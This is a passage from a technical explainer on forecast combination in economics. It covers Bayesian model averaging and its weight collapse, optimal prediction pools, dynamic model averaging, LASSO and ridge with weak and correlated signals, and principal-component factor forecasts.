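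When models differ in size, each extra coefficient divides the weight by √(1 + φ). One convention sets φ equal to T. With 200 observations, an added predictor must then raise R² from 0.30 to about 0.318 to keep the odds even between the larger and smaller models. A forecaster who makes φ enormous to limit the prior's influence ends up with the smallest model, regardless of the data.

### How a small advantage becomes near certainty

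The marginal likelihood is also a record of past forecasts. It equals the product, over all past months, of the density that the model gave to each outcome using only earlier data. With equal priors, the log of the odds between two models is therefore the difference between their log predictive scores:

log odds = Σ_t [log p_1(y_t) − log p_2(y_t)]

This keeps growing because it is a sum, not an average. Suppose one model's log score is better by an average of 0.05 a month.

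| Months | Log odds | Odds | Weight on the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 120 | 6 | 403 to 1 | 0.998 |
| 180 | 9 | 8,103 to 1 | 0.9999 |

An advantage of 0.05 is small. If both forecasts are normal with the same standard deviation, it means the worse model's RMSE is about 5% higher. By the earlier condition for two forecasts, the plain average would still beat the better model as long as the correlation between the two models' errors was below about 0.91. Yet after 15 years, BMA puts almost all the weight on the better model.

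Luck can produce the same result when neither model is better. Suppose two forecasts always differ by 0.3 standard deviations of the error and the best possible forecast lies halfway between them. Each month's outcome favours one or the other by chance. After 180 months, the log odds have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 × √180, or about 4. About a quarter of the time, BMA then puts more than 99% of the weight on one model, even though the two are equally good and their plain average is better than either.

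Geweke and Amisano's *Prediction with Misspecified Models* compares three models of the American economy. The best model's log score was only 0.08 a quarter higher than the second-best's. Over 179 quarters, this adds up to log odds of 14.3, leaving the second model with less than a millionth of the weight. Bianchi and McAlinn's BMA weights similarly concentrated on one model.

### When every candidate is false

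If one of the candidate models is true, a forecaster should want the weights to collapse onto one model, because BMA eventually concentrates them on the true model and averages over the candidates until then. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) describes the mixture as optimal in this case, provided the prior covers the process that generated the data. But economists don't believe that a regression of inflation on unemployment is literally true. Wright calls the assumption that one of the models is true unrealistic but possibly "a useful fiction" for forecasting.

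Statisticians call a problem M-open when the true model isn't among the candidates. BMA then converges to the candidate closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler distance, which is the expected log score of the true density minus that of the model. A mixture of two false models may be closer than either, but BMA doesn't evaluate mixtures, because it assigns probabilities only to the individual candidates. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) describes the result as closer to model selection than to combination.

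An example from Geweke and Amisano shows how much settling on one model can worsen a forecast. Each of the two models has its own fixed density for every observation. Model 1 fits well most of the time but gives a probability below 0.1% to a range of outcomes that occur about 5% of the time. Model 2 is much too spread out, but it covers those outcomes. The expected log score over 100 observations is −269.1 for model 1 and −307.5 for model 2, so BMA gives model 2 a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. A mixture with 9.2% of the weight on model 2 has an expected score of −230.3, close to the −225.3 of the true density.

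Model weights can still settle on one model when the method doesn't assume that any candidate is true. Kapetanios, Labhard and Price (2005), in *Forecasting using Bayesian and information theoretic model averaging*, propose weights proportional to exp(−Δ_i/2), where Δ_i is model i's Akaike information criterion minus the lowest in the set. The criterion is minus twice the log likelihood plus twice the number of parameters. They stress that these weights don't require the true model to be among the candidates. But the log likelihood is a sum over time, so a steady difference in fit drives these weights towards zero and one too.

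### Optimal prediction pools

Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, change what the weights are for. They choose non-negative weights that sum to one and maximize the log score of the mixture itself:

Σ_t log [Σ_i w_i p_i(y_t)]

With two models, the derivative of the combined forecast's average log score, taken where model 1 has all the weight, shows that model 2 should get some weight exactly when the average of p_2(y_t)/p_1(y_t) is above one. BMA's weights depend instead on the average of the log of that ratio, which can be negative even when the average ratio is well above one.

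Suppose that model 2 gives the outcome half as much density as model 1 in nine months out of ten, and ten times as much in the other month. The log of the ratio of model 2's density to model 1's averages −0.39 a month, so BMA soon gives model 2 almost no weight. The ratio itself averages 1.45, which is above one, so the pool gives model 2 some weight, and the best weight is exactly 10%. If model 1 were true, the ratio would average one in the long run, and the pool would also give model 1 all the weight.

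In larger pools, even the model with the best individual score can get zero weight. Geweke and Amisano construct a case with two periods, in which model A gives a density of 0.4 to the outcome in each period, B gives 0.1 and 1.0, and C gives 1.0 and 0.1. Model A has the best total log score. But an equal mixture of B and C gives 0.55 in both periods, and adding any weight on A would lower that density.

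They test pools on 7,324 daily returns of the S&P 500 from 1976 to 2005, using six models that differ mainly in how they treat volatility. The best single model beat the next best by 19 log points, which in BMA would mean odds of more than 100 million to one in its favor. The optimal pool kept three of the six models and gave the best single model the largest weight. Yet removing that model lowered the pool's score by only 15.5 points, while removing the model with the smallest positive weight lowered it by 31.3. A pool that chose its weights each day from past data alone beat the best single model by 48 points. The gain was reliable but small, about 0.0065 log points a day.

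The gain was much larger for the three macroeconomic models in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, which forecast seven quarterly series, including inflation and output growth. The three are a structural model built from economic theory, a vector autoregression that relates each series to past values of all seven, and a factor model that uses a few common components. The table shows average log scores per quarter, where higher is better. The optimal weights are those one would choose for each period in hindsight.

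| | 1966–2010 | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural model | −6.19 | −7.36 | −4.76 | −8.92 |
| Vector autoregression | −6.29 | −8.02 | −4.48 | −8.95 |
| Factor model | −6.11 | −7.12 | −4.81 | −9.06 |
| Pool, optimal weights | −5.80 | −6.82 | −4.39 | −8.65 |
| Pool, equal weights | −5.80 | −6.85 | −4.49 | −8.66 |

Over the whole period, equal weights scored almost exactly as well as the optimal weights, which could only be chosen in hindsight. The forecast combination puzzle therefore also appears in density forecasts. A small initial weight on a new model helps most, because it covers outcomes to which the other models gave almost no probability. Beyond that, changing the weights has little effect on the score, so estimating them precisely helps little.

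BMA put essentially all its weight on the factor model from the early 1970s onwards, even though that model was the worst of the three from 1985 to 2007. By 1985 the factor model led the vector autoregression by roughly 68 log points. The autoregression forecast better over the next 23 years, but that reduced the lead by only about 31 log points.

### Letting old evidence fade

Dynamic model averaging lets old forecasts count for less. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, developed it to predict the thickness of metal strip leaving a rolling mill. Before each new outcome, the method raises every model's weight to a power α slightly below one and rescales the weights to sum to one, which moves them towards equality. After the outcome, it multiplies each weight by the density that the model gave to it and rescales again. With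 equal starting weights, the log odds become

Σ_t α^(n−t) [log p_1(y_t) − log p_2(y_t)]

where n is the latest month. Setting α = 1 restores ordinary BMA. With α below one, a steady advantage of 0.05 a month can never produce log odds above 0.05/(1 − α). For α = 0.99 the ceiling is 5, or odds of about 148 to 1, and for α = 0.95 it is 1, or 2.7 to 1. In the earlier example with two equally good models, α = 0.99 cuts the chance of a weight above 99% from about a quarter to 3%.

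Koop and Korobilis (2011), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, applied the method to quarterly inflation, where it did better than conventional BMA. With a forgetting factor of α = 0.99, a forecast from five years ago counts about 80% as much as the latest one, and with α = 0.95 about 35%. Forgetting is much faster in monthly data, where the same values of α reduce the weight after five years to about 55% and 5%.

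The method also has a forgetting factor for the coefficients within each model. It slightly increases their estimated uncertainty each period, so new data can always change the estimates. Together, the two factors avoid an otherwise impossible calculation. Koop and Korobilis have 14 predictors, each of which a model can include or leave out, which makes 16,384 possible models. Fully describing how the best model changes would require a probability for every move from one model to another, or 268 million probabilities.

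Ordinary BMA can also fail for a numerical reason. In the S&P 500 data, the simplest model trailed the best by 1,253 log points. Standard computer arithmetic rounds a weight of e^(−1253) to zero, and because BMA updates weights by multiplication, the weight then stays at zero however well the model later forecasts. *Bayesian Ensembling* warns that weights can therefore get stuck on the wrong model. Raftery and colleagues prevent this by adding a tiny constant to every weight.

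At the rolling mill, averaging over 17 models helped most at the start, when conditions were unstable. Its mean squared error in that period was 68.9, compared with 77.5 for the best of the three models that engineers had proposed. Afterwards the two errors were almost equal, at 20.6 and 20.7.

The main drawback of forgetting is that someone has to choose the forgetting factors. Raftery and colleagues found that values from 0.97 to 0.995 gave similar results. But Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis, in *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting*, report that performance depends critically on the choice, and they propose an algorithm that adjusts the coefficients' factor as data arrive. Forgetting also discards useful evidence if one model is best throughout. By the usual rule of thumb, a forgetting factor α gives an effective sample of 1/(1 − α) observations,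 which is 100 for α = 0.99 and 20 for α = 0.95.

### Rolling windows and weights that move

A cruder way to discount old data is to compute BMA weights from a rolling window of, say, 24 months. An advantage of 0.05 a month then gives odds of at most 3.3 to 1. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (Luo, Kang and Luo, 2025) compares a 24-month window with full-sample BMA in forecasts of the real oil price from 1992 to 2024. The window lowered the RMSE by 4% one month ahead, 11% three months ahead and 2% six months ahead.

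More elaborate methods treat the weights as unknown quantities that change over time. In the version that Luo and colleagues build on, each model has a hidden score x_i that follows a random walk, and its weight is exp(x_i)/Σ_j exp(x_j). A particle filter simulates a thousand paths for the scores and favours those whose combined forecast came close to the outcome. Because the filter evaluates the combined forecast and not each model separately, the method doesn't assume that any one model is true. Luo and colleagues add a term that can raise the weight of models whose current forecasts differ from the rest.

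Luo and colleagues report very large gains. One month ahead, their method had an RMSE of 1.34, compared with 2.33 for a no-change forecast and 2.24 for equal weights. There are good reasons to doubt these figures. In their printed algorithm, the forecast for each month comes after a step that uses that month's outcome to reweight the simulated paths. If the tests followed that order, the weights already included information about the outcome being forecast. They also choose two starting values by searching for the lowest forecast error, apparently on the same oil data.

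Their density scores have a separate problem. On their scale, where lower is better, equal weights score 2.99 one month ahead, while all five components score between 1.93 and 1.98. A mixture's log score can't be worse than the weighted average of its components' scores, so the equal-weights density they scored can't have been a plain mixture of those five.

Gains were much smaller in another study of oil prices, *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026), where weights that adapt to recent performance improved only incrementally on fixed weights between 2008 and 2025. *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series* (2022) describes pools with moving weights as often more accurate than simpler methods but slower to compute, and dynamic model averaging as an alternative that takes little computing time.

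The best weights may also depend on the outcome itself, if one model is more accurate when inflation is high and another when it is low. The statistician Mike West recalls in *A Conversation with Mike West* (2025) that this idea helped prompt Bayesian predictive synthesis, which treats models as experts whose opinions the forecaster has to interpret.

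## When does LASSO help a forecast, and when does it hurt?

Pools and Bayesian averages keep many models and decide how much each should count. LASSO, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, fits one regression on all the predictors and drops most of them in the process. It chooses the coefficients that minimize

Σ_t [y(t+1) − a − b′x(t)]² + λ Σ_j |b_j|

The first term is the sum of squared errors, and the second is the penalty, weighted by λ. When λ = 0, LASSO is the same as ordinary least squares. As λ rises, more coefficients become exactly zero, until only the intercept remains and the forecast is the historical average. Forecasters usually divide each predictor by its standard deviation first, because the penalty would otherwise depend on the predictor's units.

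### The soft-threshold rule

When the predictors are uncorrelated and have a variance of one, LASSO treats each coefficient separately. Let B be the least-squares estimate of one coefficient. Its part of the objective is, apart from a constant,

T(b − B)² + λ|b|

Moving b from zero towards B lowers the first term at an initial rate of 2T|B| and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. The move lowers their sum only if |B| is larger than c = λ/(2T). LASSO therefore sets a coefficient to zero if |B| is at most c, and otherwise pulls it towards zero by c. With c = 0.10, estimates of 0.30, 0.12 and −0.07 become 0.20, 0.02 and 0.

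Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared coefficients instead. With uncorrelated predictors, it multiplies every estimate by the same factor, T/(T + λ), and never sets one exactly to zero. The elastic net combines the two penalties. Adaptive LASSO penalizes each coefficient in inverse proportion to the size of a first-round estimate, usually raised to some power, so it shrinks large coefficients little and small ones a lot. Post-LASSO uses LASSO only to select predictors and then re-estimates their coefficients by least squares, which undoes the shrinkage.

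### Weak signals

Whether the threshold helps depends on how the predictive power is spread across the predictors. The table covers a case with 300 months of data and 100 uncorrelated predictors, where each least-squares coefficient has a standard error of σ/√300. It shows how much each method adds to the expected squared error, in units of σ², when the forecaster knows the best penalty.

| True coefficients | Ignore all predictors | Least squares | Ridge | LASSO |
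|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 standard errors, 96 zeros | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.058 |
| 100 of 1 standard error | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.235 |
| 9 of 1 standard error, 91 zeros | 0.030 | 0.333 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| 100 of 0.3 standard errors | 0.030 | 0.333 | 0.028 | 0.030 |

The predictors have the same total predictive power in the first two rows. LASSO forecasts far better than ridge when all of that power comes from four predictors, but worse when it is spread across a hundred. In the last two rows, the predictors together explain about 3% of the variance, which is closer to the figure for monthly stock returns. Ridge then forecasts slightly better than ignoring the predictors, with an R-squared of about 0.24%. LASSO gains almost nothing, even when 91 of the 100 true coefficients are zero.

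The reason is that LASSO selects weak predictors only slightly more often than useless ones. With a threshold of two standard errors, it selects a predictor whose true coefficient is 0.3 standard errors 5.5% of the time and a useless predictor 4.6% of the time. Lowering the threshold lets in more noise. At one standard error, LASSO adds 0.070σ² in the last row, more than twice what ignoring every predictor adds.

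Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, prove a general version of this result. They call signals weak when, as the sample and the number of predictors grow, a forecast of zero becomes as accurate as the best possible forecast. Ridge still does slightly better than zero when signals are weak, and their formula implies that it does so at any penalty above half the best one. LASSO doesn't beat zero at any penalty. The proof assumes normally distributed predictors, but their simulations suggest that this assumption matters little.

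Ridge is not always safer than LASSO. In the simulations of *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018), ridge forecast much worse than LASSO in many settings with moderate or strong signals, and about as well when signals were weak. Adaptive LASSO had the largest errors when signals were weak, presumably because its first-round estimates were mostly noise. *The Risk of Machine Learning* (2017) also reports that LASSO is more robust across patterns of coefficients, although ridge does better when no coefficient is zero.

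### Correlated predictors

Economic predictors are strongly correlated, and LASSO chooses among similar ones almost arbitrarily. Suppose two predictors are identical. Coefficients of 0.4 and 0, 0 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.2 all give the same forecast and the same LASSO penalty. The ridge penalty is 0.16 in the first two cases and 0.08 in the third, so ridge splits the coefficient equally.

Even when predictors are not identical, chance can determine which one LASSO selects. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between their sample correlations with the target has a standard error of about 0.018 over 300 months. A few new observations can change which correlation is larger, and LASSO may then replace, for example, manufacturing employment with total employment.

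Gu, Kelly and Xiu simulated this problem in the *Internet Appendix* to their study of stock returns, using 200 candidate predictors of which only three mattered. LASSO selected each of the three in 85% to 95% of the samples. It also selected three redundant predictors, which were correlated with the true ones, about half the time or more, but picked the rest only 6% of the time on average. Its forecasts were still good. Their out-of-sample R-squared was 4.25%, compared with 3.39% for ridge, −1.35% for least squares and 5.52% for a regression on the three true predictors.

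Swapping similar predictors therefore harms an economist's explanation of the forecast more than the forecast itself. Correlation also weakens the case for selecting predictors at all. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the limited use of sparse methods in macroeconomics to how strongly the series move together. If ten series each measure the state of the economy with some independent noise, using all ten averages out more of that noise than using one or two.

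LASSO forecasts also depend on how the predictors are defined. Suppose the target depends on the spread between a long and a short interest rate, with coefficient k. A model that uses both rates needs coefficients of k and −k, while a model that uses the spread and the short rate needs only a coefficient of k on the spread. Least squares gives the same forecasts either way. But if each rate has a standard deviation of 3 points and the spread has one of 1 point, LASSO with standardized predictors penalizes the first version six times as much.

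Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, found the same kind of sensitivity in three empirical applications. Changes that don't affect least squares, such as using a different baseline category, moved sparsity-based estimates by two standard errors or more. They were estimating coefficients, where such errors matter more than in forecasting.

### Persistent predictors

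Like random walks, many predictors drift for years without returning to a fixed mean. Some drift together, so a combination such as the dividend-price ratio is much more stable than dividends or prices alone. Economists call such series cointegrated. LASSO penalizes each series separately, without accounting for this link.

Lee, Shi and Gao (2018) show in *On LASSO for Predictive Regression* that adaptive LASSO can keep some series from an irrelevant cointegrated group, even in a very long sample, though it does remove at least one. They therefore run it again on the series it kept, a method they call the twin adaptive LASSO. A series left without those it was cointegrated with behaves like an ordinary random walk, whose coefficient can be estimated much more precisely, so the second round can remove it. Their theory covers a fixed number of predictors and a growing sample.

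Mei and Shi (2022), in *On LASSO for High Dimensional Predictive Regression*, study LASSO when predictors can outnumber observations. LASSO keeps its theoretical guarantees with a mix of stationary, nonstationary and cointegrated predictors if the forecaster standardizes them. Without standardization, it runs into several problems.

They also forecast American unemployment with 121 series from FRED-MD. Standardized LASSO was more accurate than the unstandardized version, and the raw series did better than the usual growth rates and differences. Unemployment is very persistent, so transforming the predictors can remove the slow movements that help to forecast it. LASSO can select useful predictors when the target has strong signals, and here the error fell further when lags, past unemployment and common factors raised the number of predictors to 504.

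### Choosing the penalty

A forecaster doesn't know the best penalty λ and usually picks it by cross-validation. In the standard version, the forecaster divides the data into, say, ten parts, estimates the regression on nine and measures its errors on the tenth. After repeating this with each part left out once, the forecaster chooses the λ with the smallest total error.

Cross-validation assumes that the data left out are independent of the rest. But annual inflation readings for nearby months overlap. If June is in the test data and July is in the estimation data, the two readings share eleven of their twelve monthly price changes. When the predictors are also persistent, too light a penalty can look accurate because it lets the regression fit those shared changes.

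*Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a remedy that leaves a gap on each side of the test data. For annual inflation, the gap would have to be at least eleven months. Another option is to test only on later data, as in a real forecast. *lassopack* (2019), an article on a statistical program, explains how to do this for any forecast horizon. Standard cross-validation remains valid for a pure autoregression with uncorrelated errors, but few forecasting regressions fit that description. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) acknowledges that the assumptions of standard cross-validation don't suit time series, but still uses it to select the penalty, with ten parts and no gaps, on quarterly data that begin in 1979.

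The best penalty can change over time, which weakens testing on later data. *An Improved Online Penalty Parameter Selection Procedure* (2020) therefore proposes updating the penalty as data arrive. But short samples limit every procedure. In the last row of the table on weak signals, the best ridge penalty reduces the squared error by 0.0025σ². Measured over 300 months, that reduction has a standard error of about 0.006σ², so even a properly run test will often pick the wrong penalty.

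### Are economic data sparse?

LASSO works best if only a few predictors matter. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tested that assumption with a prior that allows for both sparse and dense models. Each coefficient has probability q of being drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ², and is otherwise zero. A low q means a sparse model, and a low γ means strong shrinkage. They estimated both from the data, using uniform priors between zero and one for q and the regression's R-squared.

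The table combines their results for six forecasting problems with the out-of-sample R-squared that Shen and Xiu later obtained on updated data. For individual stocks, Shen and Xiu used a different and larger set of predictors.

| Target | Predictors | Observations | Most probable share of predictors included | Ridge R² | LASSO R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, monthly | 130 | 659 | 23% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
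| GDP growth across countries | 60 | 90 | All | 6.6% | −14.6% |
| US equity premium, annual | 16 | 68 | All, but nearly flat | 0.8% | −12.2% |
| Individual stock returns, monthly | 144 | 1.4 million | Intermediate | 0.19% | 0.10% |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Close to zero | 0.5% | −1.0% |
| US court rulings on seized property | 138 | 312 | All | 26.3% | 20.4% |

Only the murder data gave clear evidence of a sparse model. Forecasting industrial production seems to require about 30 of the 130 predictors, but Giannone and colleagues couldn't tell which 30. Many different sets fitted about equally well, partly because the predictors are so similar. The posterior probability is therefore spread over many models, unlike in the examples where Bayesian model averaging concentrated it on one.

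Averaging over all these models usually gave better forecasts than picking one small model by posterior probability, LASSO or post-LASSO. In simulations with 100 active predictors, LASSO also greatly underestimated that number. Giannone and colleagues conclude that economic data often appear sparse only because researchers assume sparsity.

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, reply that the result depends on the prior. A normal distribution puts much of its probability near zero. The data can hardly distinguish a tiny coefficient from zero, so the model may include many predictors that have almost no effect.

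To test this, Fava and Lopes added two series of random numbers to each of five datasets. The model included the two series 71% and 48% of the time for the equity premium, 56% and 55% for GDP growth across countries, 12% and 21% for industrial production, and 2% and 4% for murder rates. They drew only one pair of random series per dataset, so the exact percentages could easily have been different.

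They then replaced the normal distribution with a Student-t with four degrees of freedom, which allows a few large coefficients among many small ones. Only seven of the 130 predictors of industrial production now had an inclusion probability above 50%. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 of 138 to 30.

The reply rebuts the strongest reading of the original result. Under the original prior, every predictor starts with an inclusion probability of 50%. If a series of random numbers ends up at 48%, the 68 annual observations have barely changed that probability, and similar figures for real predictors are no evidence that they matter. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) also found that estimates of sparsity in systems of macroeconomic equations depended strongly on the prior. But Fava and Lopes say their findings don't contradict the practical conclusion that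 economists shouldn't assume sparsity without evidence. Averaging also forecast better than selecting one small model, and that result doesn't depend on how one interprets q.

Shen and Xiu's explanation could reconcile the two sides. LASSO may do badly because the true signals are weak, even if they are few. The murder data fit this explanation, since the posterior favoured a sparse model but ridge still forecast slightly better than LASSO. Ridge and LASSO tied on industrial production, where the signals are stronger. They also tied against an autoregressive benchmark, at 3.5% for ridge and 3.7% for LASSO.

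Some of the gaps in the table should be read with caution. A few extreme values drove LASSO's score for GDP growth, and without them it was −0.6%. The equity premium result rests on 57 annual forecasts, the first of which used only 17 observations. A heavy enough penalty would have given LASSO an R-squared of zero, so its −12.2% shows how much a badly chosen penalty can worsen a forecast. Ridge's 0.8% is too small to distinguish from zero in such a short test.

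### LASSO on the forecasts themselves

A forecaster can also apply these penalties to the weights in a combination. Ordinary LASSO pulls the weights towards zero, although the record of equal weights suggests pulling them towards 1/K, where K is the number of forecasts. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, propose partially-egalitarian LASSO, which does both. It chooses weights β to minimize

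Σ_t (y_t − Σ_i β_i f_it)² + λ₁ Σ_i |β_i| + λ₂ Σ_i |β_i − 1/k|

where f_it is forecaster i's forecast and k is the number of forecasters with non-zero weights. The first penalty discards forecasters, and the second pulls the others towards equal weights. Because k changes with the weights, the whole problem is hard to solve. Diebold and Shin therefore use LASSO to select forecasters and then shrink the survivors' weights towards 1/k in a second step.

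Diebold and Shin tested the method on the European Central Bank's survey, using forecasts of euro area GDP growth from the 23 forecasters who answered most often. The forecasts are nominally for one year ahead, but the delay in publishing GDP makes the real horizon six to eight months. The test covers 65 quarters from late 2000 to 2016. They estimated the weights on the previous 20 quarters, or fewer at the start, so there were always more forecasters than observations.

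| Method | RMSE | Average number of forecasters | Chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.50 | 23 | Nothing |
| Ridge | 1.51 | 23 | Penalty |
| LASSO | 1.52 | 2.7 | Penalty |
| LASSO towards equal weights only | 1.50 | 23 | Penalty |
| Partially-egalitarian LASSO | 1.40 | 3.0 | Penalties |
| Best single forecaster | 1.40 | 1 | Forecaster |
| Average of the four with the best recent record | 1.41 | 4 | The number four |
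| Best recent average of up to six | 1.44 | 1.8 | Maximum of six |
| The same, with the window also chosen from past data | 1.38 | 1.4 | Maximum of six |

Partially-egalitarian LASSO reduced the RMSE by about 7% compared with the plain average. The best second-step penalty was so heavy that the remaining forecasters received equal weights, so the solution was to drop about 20 of the 23 forecasters and average the rest. Those kept changed over time and weren't always the ones with the best individual records, because LASSO selects forecasters for what they add to the combination.

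These figures depend on choosing the penalty after seeing the results, so Diebold and Shin also tried simpler rules that need no penalty. Averaging the two to six forecasters with the smallest errors over the last 20 quarters gave an RMSE between 1.41 and 1.43. Also choosing the number of forecasters from past data gave 1.44. Using LASSO to pick three to six forecasters was slightly worse, at 1.45 to 1.47.

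Averaging only a few forecasts can work because the first few provide most of the benefit. If forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three of them reduces the error variance by 13% and averaging 23 reduces it by 19%. Dropping 20 of the 23 forecasters therefore loses little accuracy if they are as good as the rest, and improves accuracy if they are clearly worse.

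The evidence for keeping any exact number of forecasters is weak. None of the improvements in the table is statistically significant at the 10% level. The rule with the lowest RMSE kept only 1.4 forecasters on average, based on about two quarters of performance, so it mostly selected whoever had just done well. All the rules measure past errors against revised GDP figures from 2018, which nobody had at the time. Genre, Kenny and colleagues used the same survey and found few such improvements for GDP growth.

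### Weights from current forecasts and past records

Estimating weights from past errors is difficult when forecasters join and leave a survey. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, also use the current forecasts, before anyone knows the outcome. In its simplest form, their method chooses weights that are not negative and sum to one to minimize

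Σ_i w_i² (f_i − m)² + λ Σ_i (w_i − s_i)²

Here m is the centre of the current forecasts and s_i is a prior weight based on forecaster i's record. The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from the rest, and the penalty pulls the weights towards the prior weights.

Suppose three forecasters expect inflation of 1.8%, 2.0% and 2.8%, with a mean of 2.2%. With equal prior weights and λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20, and the combined forecast is 2.10%. If the third forecaster's good record justifies a prior weight of one half, and the others get a quarter each, the third forecaster's weight rises to 0.28 and the combined forecast rises to 2.16%.

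Su and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of Walmart's product sales and on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, where it did better than methods that use only current forecasts or only past records. It worked consistently well when the two sources had similar influence, and it relied more on past records as the number of forecasters grew.

Their theory supports a weaker claim than these tests do. With many forecasters, the method matches the plain average in both accuracy and rate of convergence, assuming the forecasts are independent draws around a common mean. But professional forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts, so a forecast close to the rest may add little information. As Su and colleagues acknowledge, a forecaster whose prediction is far from the rest may know something the others don't.

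## What do principal components keep and lose, and how do they compare with shrinkage?

LASSO picks a few predictors out of a hundred similar ones, while principal components combine all of them, usually without using the variable being forecast. If employment, output and orders all mostly reflect the business cycle, one good measure of the cycle may be more useful to a forecaster than three separate coefficients.

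### Extracting components and forecasting with them

Stock and Watson (2002), in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, assume that each predictor has a shared part and a part of its own:

x_i(t) = λ_i′F(t) + e_i(t)

Here F(t) is a short list of unobserved factors, λ_i measures how strongly predictor i responds to each factor, and e_i is the predictor's own noise. The forecaster first estimates the factors from the predictors alone, then regresses the target on them and on other useful variables w(t), such as its own past values:

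y(t+h) = a + β′F(t) + γ′w(t) + ε(t+h)

The forecaster estimates the factors with principal components. After standardizing the predictors, the forecaster chooses weights whose squares sum to one to maximize the variance of the weighted sum. This sum is the first component. The second has the largest variance among such sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's weights form an eigenvector of the predictors' correlation matrix, and the matching eigenvalue d_j is the variance of component j. With N predictors, the eigenvalues sum to N, so component j accounts for a share d_j/N of the total variance.

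If a long and a short interest rate have a correlation of 0.95, the first principal component is proportional to their sum, which represents the level of interest rates, and accounts for 97.5% of the variance. The second is proportional to their difference, the spread, and accounts for the remaining 2.5%.

Keeping only a few components makes the forecasting regression much less noisy. With 300 months of data, estimating five coefficients adds about 0.017σ² to the expected squared error, compared with 0.50σ² for a hundred. The components also contain some noise, but it averages out across predictors. If N predictors respond equally to one factor and have independent noise with variance s², their average measures the factor with an error variance of s²/N. Stock and Watson prove that as the numbers of predictors and observations both grow, the forecast approaches the one that the true factors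 and coefficients would give. This holds even if the λ_i drift slightly over time, as long as many of them don't shift together.

### Choosing how many to keep

Some criteria estimate how many factors are needed to describe the predictors. Others, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), can be applied to the forecasting regression itself. BIC adds k × log(T)/T to the log of the residual variance, where k is the number of coefficients and T is the number of observations, and selects the regression with the lowest total. With 300 months of data, BIC keeps an additional component only if it reduces the residual variance by more than about 1.9%. That threshold is sensible for inflation, but for monthly stock returns it would exclude even a component with an R-squared of 1%.

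The two kinds of criteria can disagree. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, point out that a target may depend only on the third most important factor in the predictors. The forecaster then needs three components to include that factor, and has to estimate two useless coefficients.

The method's central weakness is that it ranks components by how much of the predictors' variance they account for, which may be unrelated to the target. In the interest-rate example, a forecaster who keeps one component keeps the level. If the target depends on the spread, the forecast loses all of its predictive power, even though the component retains 97.5% of the variance. In Bianchi and McAlinn's test on inflation three months ahead, principal components had the largest RMSE of any method.

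### Why adding series can make the factors worse

The ranking also depends on which series are in the dataset. Boivin and Ng simulate two unrelated factors, with target A depending on the first and target B on the second. They measure a forecast's squared distance from the best possible one, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a constant. With 20 series for each factor, a single component follows the first factor, and the errors are 0.22 for A and 1.07 for B. Adding 40 series that mainly reflect the second factor pulls the component towards it, and the errors become 0.83 for A and 0.58 for B. Using two components reduces these errors to 0.19 and 0.25. In these simulations, keeping too few components made forecasts much worse, while keeping one too many did little harm.

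New series can also add more noise than information. Entering every series twice doubles N but leaves the error variance of the estimated factor unchanged, and adding noisier series can increase it. Averaging 20 series with a noise variance of 1 gives an error variance of 0.05. Adding 20 series with a noise variance of 4 raises it to 0.0625. The break-even noise variance for the added series is 3, as in the earlier rule for averaging two forecasts with uncorrelated errors.

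Correlated noise is common in economic data. Boivin and Ng study 147 monthly series, 115 of which have noise with a correlation above 0.5 with the noise in another series. They forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes twelve months ahead, from 1971 to 1997. The table shows average forecast errors relative to those of an autoregression.

| Series used for the components | Number | Real activity | Prices |
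|---|---|---|---|
| All | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| All, with less weight on those with correlated noise | 147 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Without those with the most correlated noise | 33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| The same, with the choice updated as data arrive | 33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Prices, money, interest rates and exchange rates only | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |

Dropping more than three quarters of the series did little harm, but the evidence that it helps is weaker. The first 33-series version uses correlations measured over the whole sample, which no forecaster could have known at the time. Updating the choice of series over time removes most of the gain for real activity and makes the price forecasts worse. The result also depends on the model used to isolate the noise. With three factors in that model instead of six, the figure for real activity rises from 0.72 to 0.94.

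The last row has the largest gain. Boivin and Ng explain that the first component of the full dataset mostly reflects real activity, which the target's own past values already capture. Components from prices and interest rates add information those values lack. The same components do not improve forecasts of price indexes, presumably because past inflation already contains most of their information.

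### Components that take the target into account

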